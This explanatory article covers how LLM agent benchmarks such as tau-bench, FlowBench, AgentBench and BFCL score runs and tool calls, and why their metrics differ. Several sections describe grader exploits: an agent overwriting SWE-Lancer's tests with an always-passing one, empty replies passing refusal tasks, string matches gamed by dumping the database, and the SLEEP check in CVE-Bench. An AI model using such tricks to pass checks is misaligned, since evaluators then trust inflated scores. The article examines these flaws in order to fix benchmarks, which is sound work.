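# How LLM agent benchmarks define their own metrics, and why agents are hard to compare across them

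## What an agent benchmark measures and how its score is produced

An agent benchmark consists of tasks for testing AI agents, an environment for them to act in, and a procedure for scoring what they did. The agents are large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a shop's order database. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track progress. Each benchmark has its own rules for what counts as success, so although scores are usually given as percentages, 60% on one benchmark can mean something quite different from 60% on another.

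### The parts of an evaluation

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that the lack of a standard definition of "agent" complicates comparison. For benchmarks, it is enough to define an agent narrowly as a language model that acts over several steps through tools, together with the software that runs it. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a corpus of results from 30 agent benchmarks, writes this as a pair, (model, scaffold). "Scaffold" is another word for the harness, the software that prompts the model, passes on its tool calls and manages its memory. The model only produces text. The harness reads that text, carries out any action it contains and returns the result to the model for the next step. The same model can get quite different results under different harnesses, so a score describes the pair.

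"Harness" also has an older sense. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) traces the word from horse tack to the test harness of software engineering, and then to the evaluation harness of machine learning, which is the software that runs a set of tasks and computes the grades. An agent harness runs while the agent works on a task. De Macedo requires it to have a loop of reasoning, action and observation, an interface to tools, some management of the model's context (the text it can take into account at once), and controls that work whether or not the model follows instructions. Changing either kind of harness can change a score, for different reasons.

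The environment is the simulated or real system the agent acts on. The agent's actions may change the environment's state, such as the contents of a database, but the agent sees only observations of that state, such as the output of a command. A task pairs an instruction with a starting state. Each attempt at a task is a run, or trial, and its trajectory is the record of everything the agent did and saw. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If a flight-booking agent ends its run by announcing that it has booked the flight, the announcement is part of the trajectory, and the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

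The grader is the code, or the judging model, that turns a finished run into a score. It may apply several checks. In the notation of Krsteski and colleagues, each check v_i gives a result r_i for the run, and a scoring rule f combines the results:

S = f(r_1, …, r_N)

With a single yes-or-no check, the score S is its result, r_1. An all-pass rule multiplies the results, so one failed check brings the score to 0. A threshold rule gives a score of 1 if a summary of the results, such as their average, reaches a fixed level. Combining the results loses information. For example, under an all-pass rule, a run that fails one check out of ten and a run that fails all ten both get 0.

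Most graders also need a reference solution, which is the set of actions, answer or final state that the benchmark treats as correct. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task, because a known solution that passes the grader shows that the task is solvable and the grader works. The reference solution need not be the best one. In one flight-booking problem from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the run failed under the grading rules as written.

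### One run from task to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, simulates the customer-service desks of an online shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the data.

In one of the shop tasks, a second language model plays a customer named Mei Davis. Its instructions, which the agent cannot see, are to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know the saving either way. The agent starts with the shop's written policy and the list of tools. It has to ask Davis for identifying details, look up the order, and work out from the policy that the shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order.

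Each tool call runs a short Python function that reads or changes the database and returns a result. Each message to the customer goes to the model that simulates the customer, which writes a reply. The run ends when the simulated customer signals that the conversation is over or when the agent has taken 30 actions.

Only then does the grader come in. The reference solution for this task contains one change to the database, the return of the bottle with the refund going to a particular credit card, and two numbers, 54.04 and 41.64, the savings Davis asked about. The grader compares the final database with the one that the reference change would produce. It also searches the agent's messages for the two numbers. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the score of the run is their product:

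r = r_action × r_output

The number of orders the agent looked up and the wording of its messages don't affect a run's score. The headline figure is the average of these zeros and ones. In 2024, Yao and colleagues reported 61.2 per cent for GPT-4o on the 115 shop tasks, meaning that about six runs in ten passed both checks.

Other benchmarks have the same stages but implement them differently. *PLE* (Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, 2026) has 85 engineering tasks and allows six hours per run. The agent works inside a container, an isolated software environment, and produces files. The evaluators grade these files outside the container, where the agent can reach neither the grader nor the reference files. Each task receives a score from 0 to 1, and the reported percentage is the mean over tasks and over three runs. An agent that earned 0.6 on every task would therefore score 60 per cent without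 getting full marks on any, whereas 60 per cent on τ-bench means that 60 per cent of the runs passed completely and the rest earned nothing.

### The contrast with a multiple-choice test

Older tests of language models had fewer moving parts. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), usually shortened to MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One function compares one answer with a key, and the score is the share of matches:

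accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[a_i = k_i]

Here a_i is the model's answer to question i, k_i is the key, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The same function scores law and physics questions, whether a model or a person answers them, so all the scores share a unit even though the subjects differ in difficulty. Unspecialised workers recruited online scored 34.5 per cent, and expert-level accuracy is estimated at roughly 89.8 per cent.

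Even in such a simple format, evaluators can choose how to ask the questions, though the answer key is fixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, looked at GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 questions with four possible answers each, and found that popular software libraries use different prompts and different settings for randomness. When Epoch AI varied these for one model, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, a spread that chance could explain with so few questions.

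An agent benchmark has no ready-made answer key. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) names two sources of difficulty. Benchmark developers must set up an environment and tools as well as a question, and the agent's output is unstructured, consisting of prose, code or edited files. The score means what it appears to mean only if two conditions hold. The agent should succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test, which the paper calls task validity. The grader should report a success if and only if the agent did succeed, which the paper calls outcome validity. Multiple-choice questions have outcome validity almost automatically once the key is correct. Developers of agent benchmarks have to establish it for each kind of task, and in doing so they create a native metric, which is the benchmark's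 own measure.

An agent's mistakes can also affect its later steps. A wrong answer on a multiple-choice test doesn't change the next question, but an agent that opens the wrong order at its second step may return the wrong item at its fourth. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar difference among agent benchmarks. In a static environment, the agent predicts the next action from recorded web pages, and an error has no consequences. In a dynamic environment, the agent's actions change what it sees next, so errors can accumulate. A single pass or fail at the end then gives little idea of how far the agent got, and some benchmarks add measures of tool use or partial progress, which each defines in its own way.

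### How each benchmark came to have its own metrics

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt at a common standard. It stated that agent evaluation lacked a systematic and standard benchmark, and that most existing benchmarks covered a single environment. It tested 27 models in eight environments, including a command line, a database, a card game and a web shop, and provided one toolkit through which any model could connect to all of them. The household, shopping and browsing environments came from earlier datasets. Despite the shared toolkit, the eight environments needed five metrics (success rate, F1, reward, game progress and step success rate), and the overall score was a weighted average of the results.

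Later benchmarks tended to address a gap in existing tests. τ-bench, by Yao and colleagues, criticizes earlier benchmarks, including AgentBench, for giving the agent all the information at the start and having no human in the loop. It adds a simulated customer, a company policy, and a new metric called pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. It uses this metric because a customer-service agent that works only some of the time is of limited use.

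In *The Landscape of Emerging AI Agent Architectures*, a survey of agent designs, Masterman, Sawtell and colleagues (2024) found that many research teams published a new benchmark alongside each new agent, which made it hard to compare several agents on the same test. Many of these benchmarks used small, hand-made sets of tasks and manual scoring. Masterman and colleagues warned that this could introduce bias, because the people who developed the method also wrote and scored the test.

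Much of the variety in how benchmarks score agents is reasonable. Unit tests, which run a program and check its behaviour, suit a benchmark of software repairs but would be useless for judging a refund. The variety does, however, make results hard to compare. The 30 benchmarks that Krsteski and colleagues collected use four kinds of grader (scripts, exact matching, LLM judges and human assessors) and three scoring rules, and some benchmarks mix several. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, concludes that task scores "differ in unit and strictness" and are therefore not directly comparable across benchmarks.

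Agent safety benchmarks also define their own metrics. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists a harm score, a safety score, an unsafe rate and a misalignment rate among the primary metrics, each from a different benchmark. It compared safety rankings on four benchmarks and found no more agreement than chance would produce, with a Kendall's W of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The different metrics may not fully explain this, because the benchmarks also test for different dangers. Readers can't tell from the four scores alone how much each cause contributes.

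### An example to score

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. A customer of an online shop asks to return an item from order A, which has arrived, and to change the address on order B, which has not shipped. The customer also asks for the refund amount and order B's delivery date. The agent has tools like those in τ-bench's retail domain. The reference solution consists of five tool calls and the two facts the customer asked for. The agent makes six calls.

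| Call | Reference solution | Agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the customer | Identify the customer |
| 2 | Read order A | Read order A |
| 3 | Read order B | Read order B |
| 4 | Return the item from order A | Return the item from order A |
| 5 | Change the address on order B | Read order A again |
| 6 | (none) | Change the address on order B, with a wrong postcode |

The agent's first four calls match the reference solution exactly, and it tells the customer the correct refund amount and delivery date. The shop has registered the return, but order B now has the wrong postcode.

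Anyone scoring this run must first decide whether the wrong postcode cancels the correct return, and whether the second look at order A is an error, a small waste or irrelevant. The address change used the right tool on the right order, so the scorer could give some credit for it or none. The two correct facts could count separately, or only if everything else is right. The six calls are the same whatever the scorer decides, but each decision can change the score, which raises the question of what must be equal for two scores to be comparable.

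## How benchmarks decide whether a task succeeded

Success rates from different agent benchmarks don't mean the same thing, because their graders use different kinds of evidence and require different amounts of it. Some graders compare the final state of a database with a stored copy, some run software tests, some look for strings in the agent's answer, and some have another language model judge the conversation. Any of these methods can miss a real failure or reject a real success. Researchers have found grading errors large enough to change which model scores higher.

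### Comparing the final database

τ-bench computes its reward as r = r_action × r_output, so an agent succeeds only if both the final database and the facts it states are correct. In the water-bottle task, an agent fails if it sends the refund to the wrong card, or if it exchanges the office chair instead, however well it explains the choice. An agent that registers the return correctly but doesn't state one of the two savings also fails, because r_output is 0.

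Comparing final states gives an objective result even though the simulated customer words its replies differently each time. This is a large part of the method's appeal for a benchmark built on open conversation.

Yao and colleagues say the design makes annotation slow but grading fast and objective. Annotation is slow because each customer's instructions must lead to exactly one outcome under the shop's policy. Mei Davis has a fallback preference for this reason. The policy allows only one of three actions: returning the bottle, exchanging the pet bed or exchanging the chair. Without the fallback, any of the three would be a reasonable choice, but the grader would accept only one.

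Yao and colleagues also admit that r = 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success. An agent that registered the return without first asking Davis to confirm would leave the database in the same state as an agent that asked. A message that contained both savings but attached each to the wrong option would also pass the string search.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) measures which mistakes are associated with failure on τ-bench. For each run, the researchers compared the number of state-changing calls, such as cancelling a booking, and the number of read-only calls with those in the reference solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing call was associated with a 96 per cent reduction in the odds of success, compared with 19 per cent for each extra or missing read-only call. They conclude that failures stem mainly from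 a small number of risky actions. The scoring rule probably accounts for some of this difference, because a read-only call cannot alter the database that the grader checks. A benchmark that scored every step could produce different results from the same runs.

### Asking a model whether the user's goals were met

*FlowBench* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can follow a written workflow, such as the procedure for handling a tenant's bill. It contains 51 scenarios from six domains, including customer service, travel and logistics. In the part that measures success, GPT-4 plays the user, working from a summary of a reference conversation. The summary lists the user's goals and the values that the agent's tool calls should contain. A session succeeds if a GPT-4 model judges that the agent achieved every goal in the summary. FlowBench also measures partial progress by reporting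 the average share of goals completed.

In 2024, GPT-4o had the highest success rates, at 43.2 per cent when it knew the scenario in advance and 40.9 per cent when it had to choose among several workflows.

Xiao and colleagues devised this procedure because they considered conventional evaluation protocols incompatible with conversations in which users refine their requests as they go. An LLM judge can accept different wordings and routes to the same goal, but the score then depends on how well the judge assesses a transcript. In FlowBench, the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the three models under test. GPT-4 models also simulated the user and wrote the summaries. An error in interpreting the conversation, or a preference, shared by these models could therefore affect the result at several points. Using the same judge for every agent still keeps the comparison between them consistent.

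τ-bench and FlowBench both give credit only for complete success, but they define it differently. The τ-bench grader checks the whole database, including records the customer never mentioned, while FlowBench's judge works from a list of goals. An agent that met every goal but also cancelled an unrelated order would fail on τ-bench and could pass on FlowBench.

### Running tests on the agent's code

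SWE-bench gives the agent a real problem report from a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent edits the code, and the grader runs unit tests to check what the edited code does. Grading by text comparison with the original human fix would reject most correct solutions, because a programming problem usually has many.

Tests can only check what their writers thought to include. A wrong patch can pass even in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tests people have vetted by hand. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed without a correct patch on 5.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7 per cent of those in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version. As a result, 24 per cent of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect.

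In KernelBench, agents must write fast programs for graphics processors. The grader runs each program and a reference program on random inputs and compares the outputs. Zhu and colleagues found that the inputs varied only in their numerical values, never in their shape or memory layout. Programs that would fail on other shapes or layouts could therefore pass, and the reported share of correct programs was about 31 percentage points too high.

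### Five metrics in one benchmark

Metrics can diverge widely even within a benchmark designed by a single team. In AgentBench, Liu and colleagues chose a metric for each of the eight environments.

| Environment | What the agent does | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Answers questions or carries out operations at a command line | Success rate |
| Database | Queries or changes a database | Success rate |
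| Knowledge graph | Answers questions from a very large network of facts | F1 |
| Digital card game | Plays against a baseline program | Reward |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Works out a hidden story by asking yes-or-no questions | Game progress |
| Household | Completes chores in a text-based house | Success rate |
| Web shopping | Finds and chooses a product | Reward |
| Web browsing | Clicks, selects and types on web pages | Step success rate |

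Most of these choices follow from the tasks. A question about the number of users on a computer has one right answer, so a success rate suits it. A hidden story has several parts, so Liu and colleagues measure the share the agent has guessed when its turns run out. A question put to a knowledge graph may have several correct answers, so they use F1, which gives partial credit when the agent finds only some of them.

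F1 combines precision, the share of the agent's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that the agent found. Suppose a question has four correct answers and the agent gives three, two of them right. Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and their harmonic mean is

F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1/2) / (2/3 + 1/2) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

For the card game, Liu and colleagues list the metric as "reward" but describe it in their text as a win rate. A win rate of 57 per cent would mean that the agent beat the baseline program in 57 games out of 100, and the same agent would score lower against a better player. The F1 score depends on the answer key, and an agent can earn 0.57 without answering any question completely. An average of the two numbers has no obvious unit.

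A step success rate is the share of single actions that an agent gets right. An agent that got nine out of ten steps right on every task would have a step success rate of 90 per cent but would complete no task without error. If each step instead had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the agent would complete a ten-step task without error about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

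### The example run under different rules

In the invented online shop example, the agent got everything right except the postcode on order B, so whether it succeeded depends on the benchmark's rule for success.

| Rule | What the grader checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final state and required strings, as in τ-bench | The whole database, plus the two facts in the agent's messages | Fail: r = 0 × 1 = 0 |
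| All goals, as in FlowBench | The return, the address change and the two facts | Fail: three of four goals met |
| Stated answers only | The two facts | Pass |
| Software tests | Whatever the tests cover | Fail if a test checks the postcode, otherwise pass |

A benchmark with only this task would report 0 per cent under the first two rules and 100 per cent under the third. The third rule would be a poor choice for a shop, but it is normal for benchmarks in which the agent looks up information without changing anything.

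If the agent had instead entered the right postcode but forgotten to mention the delivery date, it would fail on the stated answers, on the all-goals rule and on τ-bench, whose second factor would be 0. It would pass a grader that checked only the database. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026), which extends τ-bench to banking, uses such a grader, so the condition for success varies even within one family of benchmarks.

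### When the grader gives the wrong verdict

A rule that is reasonable in principle can still produce wrong verdicts. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. The checklist covers task validity (whether success depends on the ability being tested), outcome validity (whether the grader's verdict is right) and how openly developers report a benchmark's weaknesses. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting.

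An agent that returns only empty responses scores 38 per cent on the airline tasks in τ-bench, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35 per cent. Some τ-bench customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. These requests make up 19 of the 50 airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail tasks. Empty responses also leave the database unchanged, so the agent passes all 19 airline tasks of this kind.

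Including such requests is sensible because a customer-service agent must know when to refuse, and an agent that makes a forbidden change fails these tasks. But a well-founded refusal gets the same grade as silence, because both leave the database in the same state and these tasks require no string in the reply. An agent can therefore score 38 per cent on the airline tasks without knowing any of the airline's rules. The GPT-4o agent's lower score doesn't show that it was less capable than an agent that never replies. It presumably passed some tasks that required action and failed others by acting when it should have refused.

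String matching has a related flaw. In 2 per cent of the airline tasks and 3.6 per cent of the retail tasks, the required string is text copied from the database. An agent that printed the entire database to the customer would pass these tasks. The checklist therefore includes checks for whether a string matcher can handle an agent that lists every possible answer, and whether it can detect a "not" in front of the right one.

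WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic copies of websites, combines string matching, checks of the website's state and an LLM judge. Zhu and colleagues found that the string matcher ignored irrelevant additions to an answer, and that the judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". They estimated that these problems raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 per cent. They also found that the state checks cover only the part of a site that the task concerns, so damage elsewhere could go unnoticed. τ-bench does better in this respect because it compares the whole database.

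SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, had a more serious flaw. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but the agent could overwrite files in the archive without the password. An agent that replaced the tests with one that always passes could score 100 per cent without completing a job.

Errors can also lower scores. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer programs, and some of its graders check for particular elements on live web pages. The websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of the 46 problems in the Chrome browser section. This lowered one leading open-source agent's measured success rate in that section by 28 percentage points. Because errors can raise or lower scores by different amounts, a reader cannot correct for them by discounting all agent scores equally.

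### Wrong reference solutions and their repair

The claim that r = 1 is necessary for success on τ-bench holds only if the reference solution is right. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and retail task and found many incorrect reference solutions. In one retail task, the reference solution exchanged an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. In an airline task, it gave the customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows a certificate only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. An agent that followed the policy failed both tasks.

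Other reference solutions were too narrow. For one new flight booking, the grader accepted only a reservation with no checked bags, although one with three free bags would have been equally valid. The instructions for 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks were also ambiguous because they lacked some necessary detail. For example, a simulated customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when they had two on file and the grader accepted only one of them. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that inconsistencies in the data limited scores to roughly 70 per cent on the airline tasks and 92 per cent on the retail tasks.

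τ-bench Verified, a corrected version of τ-bench, accepts more than one outcome where several are valid. Three models were run on both versions, with three runs each.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |

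On the airline tasks, GPT-5 moved from last place to first. The three models were originally only a few points apart on 50 tasks, so their order was uncertain. A rise of more than 33 points for one model and 9 for another is harder to attribute to chance, which suggests that the faulty tasks penalised some models far more than others. The correction changed both instructions and reference solutions, and the scores do not separate the effects of the two changes.

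HAL, a leaderboard at Princeton University, dealt with the same problem by removing tasks. According to its *Benchmark* page for the original airline set, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in grading or specification. HAL's cleaned version keeps the other 26. The faults listed for the excluded tasks include wrong passenger details, cancellations that the policy forbids, and past dates that made the requested action impossible.

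τ²-bench, released in June 2025, added a telecom domain but kept the faulty airline and retail tasks, as Cuadron and colleagues point out. The next version, τ³-bench, followed on 18 March 2026, according to the website of its co-author Victor Barres. For this release Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, revised tasks in the airline, retail and telecom domains. Many of the revisions came from outside audits, especially Amazon's, and some from Anthropic. They correct wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the grading criteria. Sierra's announcement does not give a new score for an agent that does nothing. On any request where the right response is to refuse, a grader that checks only for an unchanged database will still pass a silent agent.

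The repairs also leave open whether the agent behaved properly on the way to the right outcome. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) had two language models rate, from 1 to 10, how well the expected behaviour in each of τ³-bench's 50 airline tasks fitted the airline's policy. The average ratings were 5.28 and 3.80. Koren and colleagues caution against reading these low ratings simply as a sign of errors, because their metric penalises the omission of steps that the policy requires. The expected behaviour usually states only the final outcome, such as whether the airline approves a cancellation. The ratings may therefore reflect the same gap that Yao and colleagues acknowledged in 2024.

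Developers have also repaired benchmarks that rely on tests. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. To detect one type of attack, its grader had searched the database's log for the command SLEEP. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database didn't execute it, and this flaw alone had inflated results by 32.5 percentage points. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, changed 28 tasks. In one, the instructions specified a query for the database system PostgreSQL, but the tests required the dialect of a different system, Spark. Several tasks that no agent had solved became solvable, which shows that a 0 on a task can result from the grader or the environment as much as from the agent.

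### Scores since 2024

GPT-4o's τ-bench scores from 2024 are now out of date. Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmark implementations from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 82.5 per cent on the retail tasks in τ²-bench, 58.0 per cent on airline and 93.9 per cent on telecom. The airline score has a standard error of about 7 points because there are so few tasks. The faulty reference solutions that τ²-bench inherited may account for much of the gap between the airline score and the other two.

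By early 2026, agents built on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were scoring well above that level. Sierra's *τ-voice* announcement reports that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 score about 85 per cent on the text version of the benchmark, compared with 54 per cent for GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. These are first-attempt success rates, and the stricter pass^k gives lower figures.

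The banking tasks in τ³-bench were much harder for the same generation of models. The best score Shi and colleagues report is 25.5 per cent, from GPT-5.2. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and it can discover some tools only by reading those documents. When Shi and colleagues gave agents the necessary documents directly, the best score rose to 39.7 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.5. To guard against shortcuts like the do-nothing agent's, reviewers checked each expected final state before the experiments and all the trajectories afterwards. The banking tasks and the older ones both require an exact match with a reference database, so the drop from about 85 to 25.5 per cent has more to do with the tasks than with the success rule.

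## How benchmarks score tool calls

A tool call consists of the name of a tool and the values the agent passes to it, such as an order number and a postcode. Some benchmarks compare an agent's calls with those in a reference solution, some check only what the calls did, and others rely on an LLM judge. The rules for comparing calls also differ, so the same run can get different tool-call F1 scores in two papers.

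*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) sorts mistakes into selection errors and argument errors. In a selection error, the agent picks the wrong tool, invents one or leaves one out. In an argument error, the tool is right but a value is missing, malformed or wrong, like the postcode in the invented shop example. The main reason to score individual calls is that a "fail" for the whole run doesn't show which kind of error occurred.

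### Precision, recall and F1 in FlowBench

In FlowBench, the test of whether agents can follow written workflows, Xiao and colleagues count a call as correct only if the agent chose the right tool and got every required parameter right. They then report precision, recall and F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

precision = correct calls / all calls the agent made

recall = reference calls the agent made / all reference calls

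In the shop example, the reference solution has five calls and the agent makes six, four of which match. The agent's second read of order A has no match because the reference solution reads that order only once, and the address change fails because the postcode is a required parameter. Precision is 4/6, or 66.7 per cent, recall is 4/5, or 80 per cent, and F1 is 72.7 per cent.

A grader could instead leave the repeated read out of the count, since it changed nothing and might have been a sensible check. Precision would then be 4/5, and F1 would rise to 80 per cent.

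F1 gives every call the same weight, whatever its consequences. Suppose a second agent enters the right postcode and does everything else the customer asked, but makes four unnecessary reads. Its recall is 100 per cent, but only five of its nine calls match, so its F1 is 71.4 per cent, slightly lower than that of the agent that sent the parcel to the wrong place.

Other papers define the same measure differently. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) calculates F1 over sets of calls, so repeated identical calls count only once. It also reports a sequence similarity, which is the length of the longest series of calls that appears in the same order in both trajectories, divided by the length of the longer trajectory. Both scores are higher if the grader compares only tool names.

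| Measure | What must match | Score for the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| F1 over all calls | Tool and required parameters | 72.7% |
| F1 over all calls, repeated read accepted | Tool and required parameters | 80.0% |
| F1 over sets of calls | Tool and required parameters | 80.0% |
| F1 over sets of tools | Tool name only | 100.0% |
| Sequence similarity | Tool and required parameters | 66.7% |
| Sequence similarity | Tool name only | 83.3% |

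The agent scores 100 per cent if the shop has a single tool for reading orders, because it then used the same four tools as the reference solution. The wrong postcode does not affect the score.

### Correct history or the agent's own history

FlowBench applies its F1 in two kinds of test, both built on 536 reference conversations with 5,313 turns. In the turn-level test, the agent receives the correct record of everything before a given turn and produces only the next action and reply, so a mistake in one turn does not affect the next. In the session-level test, the agent holds a whole conversation with a simulated user, and its earlier mistakes remain in the record. The grader then checks, for each reference call, whether the agent made a matching call at any point.

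The choice of test has a large effect on how far apart the models are. These are the F1 scores when the agent knew the scenario and had the workflow as a flowchart:

| Model | Turn-level F1 | Session-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65.4 | 48.4 |

GPT-4o leads GPT-3.5-Turbo by about 10 points in the turn-level test and by about 30 in the session-level test, probably because the turn-level test supplies the correct history, which keeps the weaker model's mistakes from affecting later turns. GPT-4o itself scores slightly better in the session-level test, perhaps because it can make a call a turn late and still get credit. Its recall was 82.6 per cent at session level and 68.9 per cent at turn level.

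Turn-level tests need no simulated user, so they take little compute and are repeatable. But the agent has to follow the reference conversation, even if it would have asked for the order number before the customer's name.

Some evaluations fall between these two designs. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a system for choosing a model for each request, scores most of its datasets one turn at a time, with the correct history. On the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, it lets the model make several calls within a turn and see their results, so the model can fix a mistake before the turn ends. Each new turn starts from the correct state. The leaderboard itself carries the state over from turn to turn, so its results aren't comparable with *Switchcraft*'s, even though the tasks are the same.

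### The Berkeley leaderboard's matching rules

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes what has become the usual benchmark for tool use, also called function calling. The current version, V4, also covers web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to the project's software page (Gorilla, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*).

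For single requests, the grader turns the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, a representation that separates the function's name from its parameters and their values, and compares it with a reference. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) explains that this method tolerates differences in formatting and argument order but is strict about types. A model could give the postcode before the order number without penalty, but it would fail if it passed the postcode as a number where the function expects text. The grader can only compare what it extracts from the model's output, and harnesses differ in how they extract it.

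The score for each request is pass or fail, with no partial credit for four correct parameters out of five. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) lists categories of requests: those that need one function, a choice among several, or several calls at once, and "irrelevance" requests, where no available function fits and the model should make no call. F1 would not work for irrelevance requests, because precision and recall are both 0/0 when neither the agent nor the reference solution makes a call.

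The multi-turn part uses different rules. It has 800 conversations in four categories, set in eight simulated services that include a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, studied the checker in the release of March 2026. After each user turn, it runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. The turn passes if two conditions hold:

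- Both copies end in the same visible state.
- Every result that the reference calls returned also appears among the results the model has obtained so far.

A conversation passes only if every turn passes. According to the *BFCL-v3* documentation for EvalScope, a separate evaluation library, a model also fails if it takes more than 20 steps in one turn.

Under these rules, extra reads don't lower the score. Extra writes don't either, as long as the final state is the same, so a model can delete a file and create it again without losing credit. The source code contains a check on the order of the calls, but the developers have switched it off. The agent in the shop example would fail because of the postcode. With the right postcode, it would pass despite the repeated read.

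The second condition still requires the model to follow part of the reference path. Suppose an agent learned everything it needed about order B from the customer's profile and changed the address correctly without opening the order. τ-bench would not penalize this, but the agent would fail under the Berkeley rules because it never obtained the result of reading order B. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) list other harmless differences that can make a model fail the whole conversation, such as writing a value in another notation or finishing work one turn earlier than scripted. They also found 31 faulty items by hand and cite an audit of four tool-calling leaderboards, including Berkeley's, in which the scorer and human reviewers disagreed in 18.5 per cent of cases.

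### When the right call is no call

Two of the four multi-turn categories test whether a model notices that something is missing. In one, the developers remove a function the model needs for a turn. In the other, they remove a detail from the user's request, such as which stock to buy. Under the task definition, the model should then ask for what is missing, and the next scripted message supplies it.

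Liu and Han found that the checker skips this turn because the reference solution has no calls there to compare against. A model that guesses a stock and places an order gets no immediate penalty, although the order may cause a mismatch later. A model that asks for clarification gets no credit, and it never gets an answer because the user is a fixed script. If it asks again on the next turn, it fails, because the checker fails any turn without a call where the reference solution has one.

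To measure what the checker leaves out, Liu and Han paired each of these turns with the same turn in an unaltered conversation. They selected 223 pairs in which the expected action changes something in the environment. They scored each model by averaging how often it acted when the information was there and how often it held back when it wasn't, so a model that always acts and one that never acts both score 50 per cent. GPT-5.4 came first of seven models, with 80.7 per cent. On the official score for the same items, it came sixth with 32.7 per cent, behind Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model that scored 52.5 per cent.

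They then added one line to GPT-5.4's instructions, telling it to act directly and not ask. The model's official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points on the two categories and on the matching unaltered conversations, but its ability to tell the two situations apart did not detectably change. The official score still fairly measures how well a model carries out the remaining turns, but it is a poor measure of the skill the developers designed these two categories to test.

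The same rule affects agents that ask for permission. Kovalenko and Redchych report that a model they had trained to confirm before destructive actions lost about 1.5 points on the leaderboard. τ-bench's grader doesn't check for a confirmation, although the written policy requires one. Confirming can therefore lower an agent's score on one benchmark and leave it unchanged on another.

### Judges and step-by-step scores

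ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark with more than 16,000 real web services, grades agents with ToolEval, an automatic evaluator. ToolEval uses an LLM judge because there are usually many ways to combine so many services. It reports a pass rate and a win rate. According to *Tool Learning in the Wild* (2024), which used the official script, an agent passes if it completes a solvable task, or if it tries the necessary tools on an unsolvable one and then gives up. For the win rate, the judge compares two agents' attempts at the same instruction and picks the better one.

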